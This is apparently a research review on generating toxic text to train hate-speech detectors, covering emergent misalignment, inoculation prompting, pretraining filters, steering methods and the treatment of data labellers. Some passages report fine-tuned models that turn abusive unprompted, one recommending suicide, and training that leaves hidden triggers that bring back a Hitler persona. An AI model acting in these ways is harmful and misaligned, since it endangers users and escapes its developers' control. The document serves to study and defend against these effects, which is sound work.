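| Qwen3 32B | 0.197 | 0.191 | 0.170 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 0.079 | 0.046 | 0.014 |
| Qwen3.8 27B | 0.001 | 0.000 | −0.001 |

Most of the models became more abusive and more discriminatory, even though none of the training sets consisted of hate speech. Removing toxic text from a training set therefore does not guarantee that the trained model won't be toxic.

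Scoring each behaviour separately can reveal problems that the eight standard questions miss. Fine-tuning on insecure code produced an average rate of zero on those questions but a discrimination score of 0.18. Among pairs of fine-tuned models with identical rates on the questions, 68% differed by more than 0.20 on at least one behaviour. A developer who has trained a model on hate speech should therefore measure abuse and discrimination directly.

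The two newest models changed least, but that does not show that newer models are immune. The LoRA method may have had little effect on Qwen3.8 because of its unusual architecture. Ministral, which changed most, also lost nearly seven percentage points on ability tests, so some of its high score may reflect general damage. Each combination had only one training run.

### What happens after training on abuse?

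A few experiments have tested models closer to the generators that developers use. Wang and colleagues tested a "helpful-only" version of GPT-4o, which OpenAI had trained to answer every request, even for cruel insults or instructions for self-harm. Before any further fine-tuning, it gave misaligned answers 7% of the time. In about half of these, it recommended suicide, with detailed instructions, to someone who had asked a harmless question about a problem in their life. Most of the rest were unrequested lists of insults or reckless instructions for dangerous activities.

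This is the most direct evidence that a generator's behaviour can spread beyond its task. OpenAI had trained the model to produce abuse on request, and it sometimes produced abuse when nobody had asked for it. The problem was confined to a few areas, unlike the broad misalignment caused by training on bad advice. Further fine-tuning on harmless text written by people made the problem up to three times as common, mostly through more answers of the same kinds.

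Bad language alone seems to do less harm. For *Profanity causes emergent misalignment, but with qualitatively different results than insecure code*, a blogger writing as megasilverfist had a language model add swearing to factual answers on random encyclopedia topics without changing the facts. That model and a second one then screened out hostile or inaccurate rewrites. The blogger fine-tuned one copy of Llama 3.1 8B on the remaining examples, about 2,000 in all, and another copy on the original polite answers.

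The swearing model became crude in general conversation, but rarely malicious. The blogger read the 75 answers that an automatic judge had rated worst and found 10 clearly malicious, compared with none from the model trained on polite answers. The judge tended to mark down harmless answers for swearing, even when told to ignore it. Automatic scores can therefore exaggerate how far misalignment has spread after training on toxic text. This was a small experiment with one model, and the blogger classified most of the answers alone.

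In a follow-up, megasilverfist reported that models trained on profanity and on other data had several distinct directions of misalignment, in line with the results of Li and colleagues. Other data that breaks social norms can also cause emergent misalignment. In *Will Any Crap Cause Emergent Misalignment?*, Bostock (2025) found that training on harmless answers that mentioned excrement was enough. Hate speech combines offensive wording with hostility towards people, so experiments on profanity alone probably underestimate the effect of training on hate speech.

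### Asking for the bad behaviour during training

The teaching control suggests a remedy called inoculation prompting, which means requesting the bad behaviour in the training prompt and leaving that request out when people use the model. Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues (2025) tried it on toxic text, flawed code and other problems in *Inoculation Prompting*.

They fine-tuned Qwen2 7B on 24,000 Reddit posts and replies from a forum where people invite others to change their views. They had selected replies that were both persuasive and toxic, and wanted the model to learn the persuasion without the abuse. In the inoculated versions, each training prompt also asked for a mean or harassing reply. They then tested the model without that request and scored its replies for harassment using OpenAI's moderation service.

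Four of the five inoculation prompts reduced harassment more than the comparison method of normal training plus an instruction to behave well during the test. Strongly worded requests for a mean, disrespectful reply worked better than a mild request for harassment. A request for a reply that would trigger a moderation system did not work. The successful prompts also made the replies slightly more persuasive, perhaps because the model used to score persuasiveness rated less abusive replies higher.

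This may help because the model already expects insults when the prompt asks for them. Suppose it gives the next word of an insulting reply a probability of 0.02 after an ordinary prompt, for a loss of about 3.9, but 0.5 after a prompt that asks for insults, for a loss of about 0.7. The lower loss means that training puts less pressure on the model to become more insulting in general. Consistent with this, prompts that drew more toxicity from the model before fine-tuning tended to work better as inoculation, with a correlation of 0.69 in the Reddit experiment.

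Inoculation can also leave a trigger. Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4.1 on insecure code with an instruction that described the model as malicious. The resulting models could still misbehave when given a harmless instruction at test time, such as an instruction to be honest. Misbehaviour was especially common when the instruction encouraged political incorrectness. The same instructions did not have this effect on the original GPT-4.1 or on a version trained on secure code.

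In another of their experiments, the training data combined 3,000 ordinary examples with 90 answers that matched details of Hitler's biography, such as his favourite composer. When prompted in the format of those 90 examples, models trained without inoculation called themselves Hitler 31% of the time. Of ten models trained with an inoculation prompt about playing unexpected characters, seven did so in at most 1% of answers. Restoring that prompt raised the rate to nearly 100%, and even an instruction never to play unexpected characters could trigger the behaviour. A different inoculation prompt suppressed the behaviour better, and only wording very similar to that prompt brought it back.

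Training a model on its own outputs can reduce misaligned answers. When GPT-4.1 learned to give wrong trivia answers from examples it had written itself, the original inoculation prompt led to misaligned answers 11.6% of the time, compared with 21.6% when another model had written the examples. Training on its own outputs did not help Qwen3 32B.

These triggers matter less for a private generator, whose developers want toxic text when they ask for it, than for a public chatbot, where a user could write something similar by chance. Inoculation also made a model worse at following instructions when Wichers and colleagues applied it to non-toxic Reddit replies.

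### One model as guard and chatbot

Using one model as both chatbot and classifier saves computation, and Claude Fable 5 has already assessed its own conversations for misuse. But nobody seems to have published an experiment that trains a chatbot to classify toxic text and then measures whether its own writing becomes more toxic. Classifier training usually puts the abuse in the prompt and a verdict in the response, which is a reason to expect less harm than from training a model to generate abuse. The risk increases if the same model also learns to write abusive examples or imitate attackers.

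*Teaching Models to Understand (but not Generate) High-risk Data* (2025) describes SLUNG, a method for training a model to understand high-risk text without learning to generate it. The researchers continued pretraining an open language model with toxic Reddit posts that a filter had removed from its original data. Ordinary pretraining would reward the model for predicting every word in these posts, including the abuse. The masked version of SLUNG doesn't reward the model for predicting toxic passages, but keeps them as context for the text that follows. The unlikelihood version also penalises the model for giving toxic words a high probability.

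The researchers found the unlikelihood version more sensitive to wrong labels than the masked version. If the toxicity classifier flags many normal texts as toxic, the penalty trains the model not to write normal language. This is a practical concern for synthetic data, whose toxic labels are often wrong.

### Leaks into later training sets

Developers often publish toxic datasets so that others can train and test classifiers. A later developer who collects text from the web may pick up the examples without their labels or the explanation of their purpose. A model trained on that text would then lack the context that made the teaching control less harmful. Published test sets can also end up in training data. EMERGE includes 158 items based on ToxiGen, and Domingues and colleagues could not rule out that the models they tested had already been pretrained on some of the benchmark's material.

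Leaked examples would normally be a tiny part of a much larger training set. The mixing experiments suggest that dilution can hide an effect instead of removing it. But they used fine-tuning sets of a few thousand examples, and pretraining on toxic text may have different effects. Changing other parts of the pretraining data may not protect a model either. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) varied the text about AI systems in the pretraining data of four models. All four, including the one given extra examples of well-behaved AI, became misaligned after fine-tuning on each of three bad datasets.

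Content filters can remove obvious abuse, but they can't catch every example that weakens a model's safety. *Follow the Gradient* (Reddy, Abbas and colleagues, 2026) compared the changes that individual examples would make to a model's weights. In a model fine-tuned on insecure code, the changes from insecure code resembled those from the model's harmful answers more than the changes from secure code did. This similarity separated the two kinds of code with an AUC of 0.865 in a Mistral model, but only 0.604 in a Qwen model. The team then removed the 20% of a general training set whose effects were most similar to those of unsafe answers. This reduced the success of one automated attack by up to 22%, more than filtering with a language model that judged each text's content.

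Training on a model's outputs can also pass on a trait that nobody can see in them. Cloud and colleagues called this subliminal learning in 2025. In their experiments, a model with a certain preference wrote lists of numbers, and a second model fine-tuned on those lists acquired the same preference. Misalignment could spread this way too, even after the researchers filtered the data. A toxic generator might therefore pass on a trait through the harmless half of its dataset, or through text written for an unrelated purpose. The effect largely depended on the models sharing the same starting weights, so using a generator from a different model family should reduce this risk.

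## Is a language model better off never having read toxic text?

Fine-tuning changes a model that has already learned from a much larger body of text. In that earlier stage, called pretraining, the model learns to predict each token from the ones before it, using billions or trillions of tokens, mostly from the web. Training on a hateful post makes the model more likely to produce hateful words in similar contexts.

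Developers can remove toxic text before pretraining, and most do some filtering. Cohere's report *Command A* (2025) describes blocking websites known for sexual content or child abuse, then using a classifier to remove low-quality text. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes removing sexual and similar material, along with sensitive personal data, and outlines plans for more specific filters for individual harms.

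A model learns about abuse, including its vocabulary, stereotypes and coded references, by predicting abusive text, which filtering removes. Most content classifiers start from a pretrained model, so a strict filter could leave them with less of this knowledge.

### The trade-off between writing and recognising abuse

Longpre, Yauney and colleagues (2023), in *A Pretrainer's Guide to Training Data*, pretrained 28 models of 1.5 billion parameters each to measure the effects of data choices such as filtering out toxic text. For the toxicity experiments, they used Perspective API to score the documents in C4, a large collection of web pages, and removed those above a threshold. The mildest of five filters kept 98% of the text and the strictest kept 61%. They also tried an inverse filter, which removed the 8% of the text with the lowest toxicity scores.

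The team tested how well the models recognize hate speech by fine-tuning all of them on the same datasets, including ToxiGen and the adversarial texts from Vidgen and colleagues, so any consistent difference between the models came from pretraining. They tested what the models write by giving them prompts that tend to draw out abuse and scoring the continuations for toxicity with Perspective.

The models trained with the strictest filtering wrote the least toxic text but were the worst at recognising toxicity. Those trained with the inverse filter recognised it best on every dataset. The strictest filter also lowered question-answering scores by an average of 2.7%, while the inverse filter raised them by 1.7%. Since the inverse filter removed text too, the amount of text alone cannot explain these differences.

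In another experiment, Longpre and colleagues removed one source at a time from the Pile, a collection that includes books, web pages and code. The table gives the relative change in average scores.

| Source removed | Share of text removed | Recognition of toxic text | Toxic writing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Common Crawl (web pages) | 26.9% | −1.9% | −2.1% |
| OpenWeb (web pages) | 6.9% | −1.5% | −5.2% |
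| Books | 6.9% | −1.3% | −6.2% |
| Wikipedia | 2.1% | −0.4% | +4.2% |
| Code | 19.1% | +0.2% | +0.6% |

Books and web pages contained the most toxic text, and removing them reduced the model's ability to recognize toxic text and its ability to write it. Removing code took out far more text than removing books did, but had almost no effect on either ability. However, the changes in recognition were small, and the team trained only one model for each condition. Much of the fall in toxic writing after removing books came from a measure whose margin of error was larger than the change. The team also used Perspective both to filter the text and to score the output, so abuse that Perspective misses would not appear in these results.

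Longpre and colleagues concluded that during pretraining, developers should prioritize a model's ability to recognize toxic text, because they can later reduce how much of it the model generates. The case is even stronger for classifiers that output only a score, since they cannot generate toxic text.

Filtering does have benefits that these tests did not measure. *Bias Dynamics in BabyLMs* (2026) pretrained small models on a corpus in which 3.39% of sentences were toxic or hateful. Removing those sentences clearly reduced the models' social bias and slightly hurt their performance. Removing the same number of harmless sentences hurt performance equally but reduced bias less. In this case, performance fell because the models had less text, and the extra reduction in bias came from removing toxic text.

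### Adding 4chan to the training data

If developers can remove toxicity after pretraining, the best starting model may be the one that is easiest to detoxify. *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2025) proposes that a model becomes easy to detoxify only if it is trained on a good deal of toxic text.

Their argument depends on how a network stores concepts. Many concepts seem to correspond to directions in the space of a model's activations, and a model has more concepts to represent than it has dimensions. Some directions therefore have to overlap. Li and colleagues defined the entanglement of a concept as its largest overlap with any other:

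entanglement of *i* = the largest value of |*v*ᵢ · *v*ⱼ| over all other concepts *j*

Here *v*ᵢ and *v*ⱼ are directions of length 1, so the value is 0 for a concept at right angles to all the others and 1 for one that shares a line with another. For three concepts in a plane, the lowest entanglement they can all have is 0.5, when their lines are 60 degrees apart. If toxicity has an entanglement of 0.8 with some harmless concept, moving the activations one unit along the toxic direction also moves them 0.8 units along the harmless one, so removing toxicity would damage the harmless concept too.

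The team first tested whether rare concepts are more entangled. They trained tiny transformers, the type of network used in language models, on artificial sequences with 12 features, which the networks had to represent in only four dimensions. When one group of features was rare in the training data, its entanglement was well above the average of about 0.8 for the others. As the team added more examples of the rare group, its entanglement fell towards that average. By analogy, toxicity might be badly entangled in a model that has read very little of it.

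They then pretrained versions of Olmo-1B, an open language model with about a billion parameters. The clean text came from C4 and the toxic text from 4chan, an anonymous forum known for racist and sexist posts. They kept the amount of clean text constant and raised the 4chan share from 0% to 25% in steps of five percentage points, so the total grew from 20.1 to 25.7 billion tokens. They trained two models at each share, with different random starting points.

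The models got steadily better at recognizing toxic text as the share of 4chan text in their training data rose, which is in line with what Longpre and colleagues found. The models' general ability hardly changed. With equal numbers of training tokens, accuracy on MMLU, the general exam benchmark, rose from 31.2% with no 4chan text to 32.8% at a 20% share, then fell to 31.4% at a 25% share. Guessing would give 25% accuracy, so MMLU is a weak test of models this small.

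### Measuring whether toxicity had its own direction

Li and colleagues used probes to look for toxicity inside the models. They ran 8,960 human-rated ToxiGen statements through each model and recorded the activations of all 384 attention heads at the last token. Attention heads are parts of the network that combine information from different tokens. For each head, they trained a linear classifier on four-fifths of the statements to separate toxic from harmless ones, then measured its accuracy on the rest.

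Average accuracy was about one percentage point higher in the model trained with 25% 4chan text than in the one trained with none (95% confidence interval 0.67 to 1.18). The model trained on 4chan also had more heads with especially high accuracy, which matters more for the next step because a developer can intervene on those heads and leave the others alone.

The team also counted how many of the 50 vocabulary tokens closest to the toxic direction in each model were toxic. They found about 11 in the model trained on 4chan and about 6 in the other.

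This supports the explanation but does not establish it. The probes covered only the two extremes and left out the model with a 10% share, which was the easiest to detoxify. Probe accuracy is also an indirect measure of entanglement, because a direction can separate toxic from harmless text well and still overlap with other concepts.

### Which share gave the least toxic model?

The team mainly used inference-time intervention, a form of activation steering, to remove toxicity. As the model generates text, the method shifts the activations of 30 selected attention heads away from the toxic direction at one of three strengths, without changing the model's weights. The team also tried instructing the models to be respectful.

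They tested the models on 3,000 prompts from ToxiGen and 3,000 from RealToxicityPrompts, a set of unfinished sentences that tend to draw toxic continuations. Toxicity scores run from 0 to 100. The last column shows how well the model still predicts ordinary web text, where lower is better.

| Pretraining data and later treatment | ToxiGen | RealToxicityPrompts | Loss on ordinary text |
|---|---|---|---|
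| Clean, untreated | 41.40 | 31.15 | 2.60 |
| Clean, instructed to be respectful | 32.12 | 31.00 | 2.62 |
| Clean, weak steering | 36.30 | 24.83 | 2.63 |
| Clean, medium steering | 28.31 | 20.41 | 2.72 |
| Clean, strong steering | 19.82 | 13.33 | 2.88 |
| 10% 4chan, untreated | 49.50 | 46.08 | 2.62 |
| 10% 4chan, instructed to be respectful | 29.07 | 24.84 | 2.62 |
| 10% 4chan, weak steering | 16.25 | 20.09 | 2.65 |
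| 10% 4chan, medium steering | 8.19 | 14.28 | 2.85 |
| 10% 4chan, strong steering | 2.63 | 7.11 | 3.23 |

Before treatment, the model trained with 4chan data was clearly more toxic than the clean model. After any of the treatments, it was less toxic than the clean model given the same treatment. With steering, toxicity fell as the 4chan share rose to 10% and increased at higher shares, but it stayed below that of the steered clean model.

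The lowest toxicity scores in the table came with a large drop in the model's ability. A loss of 2.60 means the model is about as uncertain as if it were choosing among 13 equally likely tokens, and a loss of 3.23 corresponds to about 25. A fairer comparison is between models with similar losses, such as the 10% model with medium steering (2.85) and the clean model with strong steering (2.88). The 10% model was much less toxic on ToxiGen but slightly more toxic on RealToxicityPrompts. Its advantage is more convincing with weak steering, when it was less toxic on both sets than the clean model with medium steering and also had a lower loss.

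The result also held for ordinary fine-tuning methods, but the size of the effect varied. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains a model on pairs of answers, one of them preferred. After DPO, the ToxiGen score was 38.86 for the clean model, 27.45 with 10% 4chan text and 26.88 with 15%. The difference was much smaller after supervised fine-tuning on good answers, with 39.27 for the clean model and 37.45 at best for the models trained on 4chan text. The best share of toxic text therefore depends on the fine-tuning method, and Li and colleagues advise developers to find it by experiment.

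### How far the result carries

Models of this size, trained on about 20 billion tokens, are tiny by current standards. A larger model has more dimensions and is usually trained on far more text, so even a small toxic share may give it enough examples to represent toxicity well. Adding more toxic text could then help less, or not at all. Nobody seems to have repeated the experiment at the scale of a leading chatbot.

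All the added text came from one forum with its own style and favourite targets. The text was also conversational, unlike C4, and the experiment had no control model trained on the same amount of polite forum posts, so some of the benefit could come from training on informal conversation rather than abuse. The experiment again measured toxicity with Perspective, which often misses implicit toxicity, so "least toxic" means least toxic according to that classifier.

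The result also depends on the removal step. A developer who publishes the model's weights cannot make users apply steering, and without it the 10% model scored 46.08 on RealToxicityPrompts, compared with 31.15 for the clean one. Even with steering, the 10% model showed no clear advantage against deliberate attacks. An automated attack succeeded on 38.5% of 200 harmful requests against the 10% model and 46% against the clean model, a difference of 15 requests that could be due to chance. Without steering, the attack succeeded at least 80% of the time against both.

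### Changing the toxic text instead of removing it

A developer can also rewrite or label toxic text to help the model learn about abuse without learning to imitate it, which is also the aim of the SLUNG method. Maini, Goyal and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Pretraining*, compared several such methods in models with 1.7 billion parameters. They scored web pages for harmfulness from 0 to 5 and pretrained models on different versions of the data. All the models then had the usual safety training, followed by harmless fine-tuning on school mathematics problems, which is known to weaken refusals. The table shows how often each model complied with harmful requests after this fine-tuning.

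| Pretraining data | Harmful requests that succeeded |
|---|---|
| All the web text, unchanged | 38.8% |
| Only text with a score of 0 | 43.8% |
| With moderately harmful text added, rewritten to explain the risks | 33.6% |
| With refusals based on the most harmful text added as well | 25.1% |
| With moral lessons based on that text added as well | 20.0% |
| With markers in harmful passages as well | about 8% |

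Training only on the safest text made the model less safe than training on everything. Maini and colleagues suggest that a model that has never encountered harmful text does not learn how to respond to it. They also placed special tokens at random in harmful passages as markers. When the finished model writes, a modified search procedure compares several possible continuations and discards the half most likely to be followed by a marker. Adding markers only during fine-tuning worked much less well, and about 30% of harmful requests succeeded.

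A later study by most of the same researchers confirmed the finding about filtering. In *When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?*, Sam, Goyal and colleagues (2026) started with safe text alone and added the rewritten text and refusals after 0%, 20% or 60% of pretraining, or never. With ordinary sampling, the models that never received these additions were the least safe straight after pretraining, and those that received them after 20% or 60% were the safest. Adding them from the start made safe and harmful text easiest to separate inside the model, especially when they included markers, and worked best with the search procedure that uses the markers. These tests measured compliance with harmful requests, which is related to toxic writing but can change independently of it.

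Labelling pretraining text can improve a model's recognition of harm without adding any abusive text. In *Beyond Safe Data*, Li, Tang and colleagues (2026) divided pretraining text into passages of up to about 100 words and had a small guard model add "safe" or "unsafe" after each one. The resulting model learned to judge its own answers in the same way. It caught 91.2% of unsafe answers, compared with 80.4% for a model that learned to do this only after pretraining, although its precision was lower (94.9% compared with 97.8%). The text came from a filtered collection of educational web pages, so the model did not need large amounts of 4chan text to get better at recognising harm. When an attacker controlled both the fine-tuning and the way the model ran, the attack success rate after fine-tuning on harmful examples rose from 7% to 79.5%.

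Rewriting toxic text has had mixed results. *Generative Data Refinement* (2025) used a language model to rewrite 4chan conversations so that they kept their information but lost the abuse, and Perspective rated the results as less toxic than conversations the same model invented. But in the BabyLM study, rewriting the toxic sentences reduced bias surprisingly little, perhaps because the rewriting model introduced its own biases. *Cleansing the Artificial Mind* (2026) reports that models fine-tuned on text they had detoxified themselves became less toxic and better at detecting implicit hate. In at least some cases, then, a model can become less likely to write abuse without getting worse at recognising it.

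### Why filtering works better for dangerous knowledge

Filtering has worked much better for keeping a model ignorant of specific facts. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) used a list of keywords to remove documents about biology that could help someone make a weapon. In one version, a classifier also checked some of the flagged documents. They then pretrained models of 6.9 billion parameters on the remaining text. The models knew much less about the subject and showed no loss of unrelated abilities. They also resisted attempts to restore the knowledge by fine-tuning for up to 10,000 steps on 300 million tokens of relevant text.

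Toxicity is different because it requires few specialised facts. A model that knows ordinary words and common stereotypes can combine them into an insult, and emergent misalignment can make a model abusive without any abusive examples. Li, Tang and colleagues illustrated the problem by training small models on invented drugs and their effects. They counted an answer as harmful if it named a drug that would cause a given injury. After they removed every such statement from the training data, attacks still got harmful answers 30.6% of the time, because the model could work backwards from ordinary descriptions of side effects. Removing every mention of the injuries nearly stopped the attacks but cut accuracy on harmless questions from 73.5% to 53.9%.

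### A toxic model as a guide to what to avoid

Developers can also keep knowledge of abuse in a separate model and use that model to steer the main one. Liu, Sap and colleagues (2021), in *DExperts*, introduced a method that uses three models. The base model writes the text, an "expert" has been fine-tuned on harmless comments, and an "anti-expert" has been fine-tuned on toxic ones. For each possible next token, the method calculates:

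new probability ∝ *P*(base) × [*P*(expert) / *P*(anti-expert)]^α

The symbol ∝ means that the results are rescaled to add up to 1, and α sets the strength of the steering. Suppose the base model gives word A a probability of 0.6 and word B 0.4. The anti-expert gives A twice the probability that the expert does, and both give B the same probability. With α at 2, the value used in the main experiments, A's probability is multiplied by (1/2)², which gives 0.15, while B stays at 0.4. After rescaling, A has a probability of about 27% and B about 73%. To keep the text fluent, the method uses only tokens that already have a fairly high probability under the base model.

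Liu and colleagues used GPT-2 Large as the base model, with about 160,000 toxic comments for the anti-expert and 1.4 million harmless ones for the expert. They sampled 25 continuations of each of 10,000 harmless prompts and measured how often at least one continuation was toxic. Perplexity measures how unlikely the text is according to another language model.

| Method | Prompts with at least one toxic continuation | Perplexity |
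|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 alone | 52.0% | 25.5 |
| Harmless expert alone | 46.4% | 40.6 |
| Base model and anti-expert only | 19.1% | 52.0 |
| All three models | 12.8% | 32.4 |

A model fine-tuned on harmless comments (the "expert") was almost as likely to produce toxic text as the original model. Most of the improvement came from using a model fine-tuned on toxic comments (the "anti-expert") to identify the words to avoid. Including the expert made the text more fluent, because contrasting two models trained on online comments separates toxicity from the general style of such comments. Small anti-experts worked as well as large ones, and about 650 toxic comments were enough to match the best earlier method.

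Shao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Detoxification for LLM*, used a toxic model to clean training data. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5 0.5B, a small language model, on the hate speech dataset from Vidgen and colleagues. A larger model then rewrote texts from the same dataset to remove the toxicity, with the small model guiding it as follows:

1. At each token, the system measures the difference δ between the two models' predictions and converts it into a strength, α = ln(1 + δ) / (1 + ln(1 + δ)). If the models agree, α is 0 and nothing changes. If δ is 1, α is about 0.41.
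2. The system lowers the scores of the tokens that the toxic model favours most strongly compared with the larger model. A higher α means that it penalises more tokens, and each one more heavily.
3. After producing several versions of the text, it keeps the one with the best combination of low toxicity and similarity to the original meaning.

The team fine-tuned GPT2-XL on the rewritten text and gave it ToxiGen prompts. The chance that at least one of 25 continuations was toxic fell from 54% for the original model to 18%, compared with 42% for the best earlier method. In a separate comparison, the chance was 48% after rewriting with instructions alone and 26% when the toxic model was added. The improvement extended to abuse about disability, a category missing from the toxic model's training data.

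The output became more repetitive, with the proportion of distinct three-word sequences falling from 0.46 to 0.22. The toxic model also made almost no difference when the rewriting model had seven billion parameters instead of three billion, so stronger rewriting models may not need it. Shao and colleagues present the method as a way to clean pretraining data, but they tested it by fine-tuning models already trained on unfiltered web text. They did not test a model trained only on cleaned text from the start.

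The same formula can also make a model more toxic. In experiments, Liu and colleagues steered text to be either positive or negative by changing the sign of α. With a toxic anti-expert, the same change would make abusive words more likely instead of less likely.

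## Is it right to produce toxic text in order to detect it?

Researchers who publish toxic datasets usually defend them in a short ethics statement. Put together, their reasons amount to an argument with five premises:

1. Undetected abuse harms people.
2. Better classifiers reduce that harm.
3. Manufactured toxic text makes classifiers better.
4. No less harmful method would improve them as much.
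5. The risks that the manufactured text adds are smaller than the benefit.

If all five premises are true, producing the text does more good than harm. But someone who thinks certain text is wrong to write, whatever it achieves, could accept all five and still reject the practice.

### Who gains from a better classifier?

*Handling and Presenting Harmful Text in NLP Research* (Kirk, Birhane and colleagues, 2022) cites evidence that online hate can severely damage its victims' mental health. Hartvigsen and colleagues point to research showing that even polite hostility often causes psychological damage to members of minorities and can reinforce other people's prejudices. But the harm depends on who reads a message and in what context, so the number of toxic texts a classifier catches is only a rough measure of the harm it prevents.

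A classifier's mistakes also do harm, often to the people it is meant to protect. Hartvigsen and colleagues warn that filters which block most text mentioning a minority could erase that minority from what language models write. A classifier that catches more abuse can still leave a group worse off if it also blocks more of the group's own speech. Developers therefore have a moral as well as a technical reason to produce harmless examples alongside the toxic ones.

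Another worry is that stronger classifiers make censorship easier. The same procedure can train a classifier to detect hatred or dissent, depending on what its owner chooses. *ToxiLab*, for example, has a political category for text targeting public figures. Politicians do receive serious abuse, but that category could also cover ordinary criticism. A leading cloud provider has since used the project's fine-tuned models for content moderation. Sangfor's guard model needed only one round of training to detect misinformation about territory. Somebody had to decide which claims about territory were false, and that is a political decision in a border dispute.

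A government that wants to censor its critics would gain little from a dataset of racist insults, since it needs examples of criticism. It could gain much more from the methods, which make it easier to train a classifier for a new category. The censorship objection therefore applies more to the methods than to any particular dataset, and it applies equally to classifiers trained on real posts. It is a good reason to control who defines the banned categories and to let people appeal, but it does little to justify not improving hate speech detectors.

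### When there is a less harmful way

Manufactured toxic text has helped most in training guard models and when people wrote it as adversarial examples. The results for machine-written hate speech are mixed, and simple edits to real posts have often worked just as well. Where they do, developers have a less harmful method, so the need to detect toxic text doesn't justify producing more of it. The case for producing it is stronger for polite hostility and new attacks on chatbots, because real examples are scarce.

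Researchers can't always know in advance whether the toxic text they generate will improve detection. Schmidhuber and Kruschwitz generated more than 500,000 texts for their six datasets, counting some from an earlier project, and found no improvement in detecting hate speech. They still published the synthetic data. One of their arguments for synthetic data in general is that it could free researchers from depending on datasets that companies own, which is a real benefit but separate from better detection. A team can decide whether to publish after seeing its results, so releasing a dataset that failed at its main purpose needs a separate justification.

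Collecting real abusive text has harms too. It can expose private details of the people who wrote it or were targeted by it, and somebody has to read and label the text.

### The Kenyan workers who labelled text for OpenAI

In November 2021, a year before it launched ChatGPT, OpenAI began sending tens of thousands of passages to Sama, an outsourcing company whose workers in Kenya labelled them. *OpenAI Used Kenyan Workers on Less Than $2 Per Hour* (Perrigo, 2023), an investigation for TIME magazine, revealed the arrangement. Much of the text seemed to come from the worst parts of the internet, and some of it described child sexual abuse, torture, murder and suicide in graphic detail. OpenAI wanted to use the labels to train a detector that would check ChatGPT's output before users saw it and could also help remove toxic text from training data.

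The workers earned between $1.32 and $2 an hour, according to Tech Newsday's *OpenAI underpaying Kenyan workers who are making platform less toxic* (2023). OpenAI confirmed that workers in Kenya helped develop a tool for tagging harmful content. Sama called itself an "ethical AI" company and claimed it had helped more than 50,000 people out of poverty.

One worker quoted in *OpenAI Used Kenyan Workers on Less Than $2 Per Hour* had recurring visions after reading a passage that described bestiality taking place in front of a young child. He said that he read such passages all week and called the experience torture. TIME also profiled Richard Mathenge, who spent months with dozens of colleagues classifying hate speech, violence and descriptions of sexual abuse. These accounts show that reading text can be traumatic even without images, though they don't show how many of the workers suffered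 lasting harm.

The dispute over this kind of work has grown since then, mostly around people who moderated posts for Meta, Facebook's owner. Mathenge, in *Data Workers Organizing*, traces the African Content Moderators Union, formed in 2023, to conditions at Sama. Muthoni's *30 ex-Meta moderators sue for Sh3.6bn over trauma, exploitation claims* reports that thirty former moderators are seeking an average of 120 million Kenyan shillings each. One of them accuses Meta and Sama's Kenyan company of abuse, intimidation and the dismissal of anyone who did not conform.

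In March, Koebler (2026) reported in *'AI Is African Intelligence'* that Kenyans were still underpaid for training and moderating AI systems, and that a group called the Data Labelers Association was fighting for better treatment. In November, Sama told its creditors that it was winding down and liquidating its assets, as Perrigo (2026) reported in *Former Meta and OpenAI Contractor Sama Liquidates, Citing Lawsuits*. A company in liquidation may have little money to compensate anyone, which makes it more important to settle whether its clients are also responsible. Later that month, Ngugi (2026) described a renewed dispute over who is accountable in *Meta Faces Fresh Pressure Over Content Moderators' Mental Health*.

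An employer can fix some of these problems and still collect the data. The 20 annotators who wrote and checked adversarial hate speech for Vidgen and colleagues earned £16 an hour, nearly 50% more than the local living wage. But better pay does not make the text less disturbing. Kirk and colleagues warn that anyone who repeatedly handles harmful text risks vicarious trauma, psychological damage from exposure to other people's suffering. They also admit that, as well-funded researchers at Western institutions, they can't claim to have given a central place to the views of underpaid labellers.

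Researchers also risk harassment when they publish. Kirk and colleagues describe a paper on online misogyny whose authors received large amounts of abuse, had their personal information published and faced public attacks from politicians.

### Does machine generation spare workers?

Schmidhuber and Kruschwitz suggest that synthetic data could reduce the burden on annotators. That depends on how many of the labels people check. Suppose a developer needs 1,000 toxic examples and wants a person to confirm every one. The table gives estimates of how much that person would have to read, based on the shares of toxic text in studies described earlier. Those studies defined toxicity differently, so the comparison is rough.

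| Source of the texts | Share that is toxic | Texts to read | Toxic texts among them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random tweets | 0.7% | about 143,000 | 1,000 |
| A typical collected dataset | 37% | about 2,700 | 1,000 |
| ToxiGen statements labelled toxic | 58% | about 1,700 | 1,000 |

Machine generation saves a lot of time, but the reader still sees 1,000 toxic texts, and much closer together. Kirk and colleagues consider dense material like this more dangerous in one way but less dangerous in another, because people who expect harmful text can prepare for it.

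Generating toxic text by machine reduces workers' exposure to it if they check only a sample. Annotators rated fewer than 4% of ToxiGen's statements, which left many wrong labels in the dataset. A developer therefore has to choose between exposing more workers to abusive text and accepting more errors that affect other people.

Machine-written text might also be less upsetting because it describes no real victim, but there is little evidence on this. ToxiGen's annotators rated statements as about equally harmful whether they imagined a human or an AI author, but these ratings don't measure distress. ToxiGen's short sentences also differ greatly from the long, graphic passages that some data workers read. A vivid description of torture could stay in someone's mind even if they knew a model had invented it.

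Using a model to generate toxic text most clearly benefits the people who would otherwise have to write it. Annotators had to write the 22,262 hateful entries in Vidgen and colleagues' dataset, and they sometimes visited hateful forums for ideas. More than half of the annotators had personally been targets of online abuse. A generator can do this work without anyone having to think like an abuser, although somebody still has to choose its examples and read some of its output.

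Better classifiers can also protect moderators from reading abuse, but only if the operator trusts the classifier enough to remove some posts automatically. In the earlier example of a site with 100,000 posts, cutting the false positive rate from 5% to 1% would reduce the number of posts moderators read from 5,850 to 1,890, but these would still include the same 900 toxic posts.

### What could an abuser do with the data?

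Vidgen and colleagues identified two ways to misuse their dataset. An abuser could train a model on it to write hate speech, or study which texts fool a classifier and use the same tricks to evade moderation. They considered both unlikely because all the weaknesses they reported were already known from earlier research, and they thought the dataset was too small and unsuitable for training a generator powerful enough to make a difference to an abuser.

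The dataset's small size now seems to offer less protection against misuse than it once did. Other researchers have since trained small generators on its texts, and in the DExperts experiments a few hundred toxic comments were enough to train a useful anti-expert, a model used to steer another model away from toxic text. An anti-expert could also be used to make a model more abusive.

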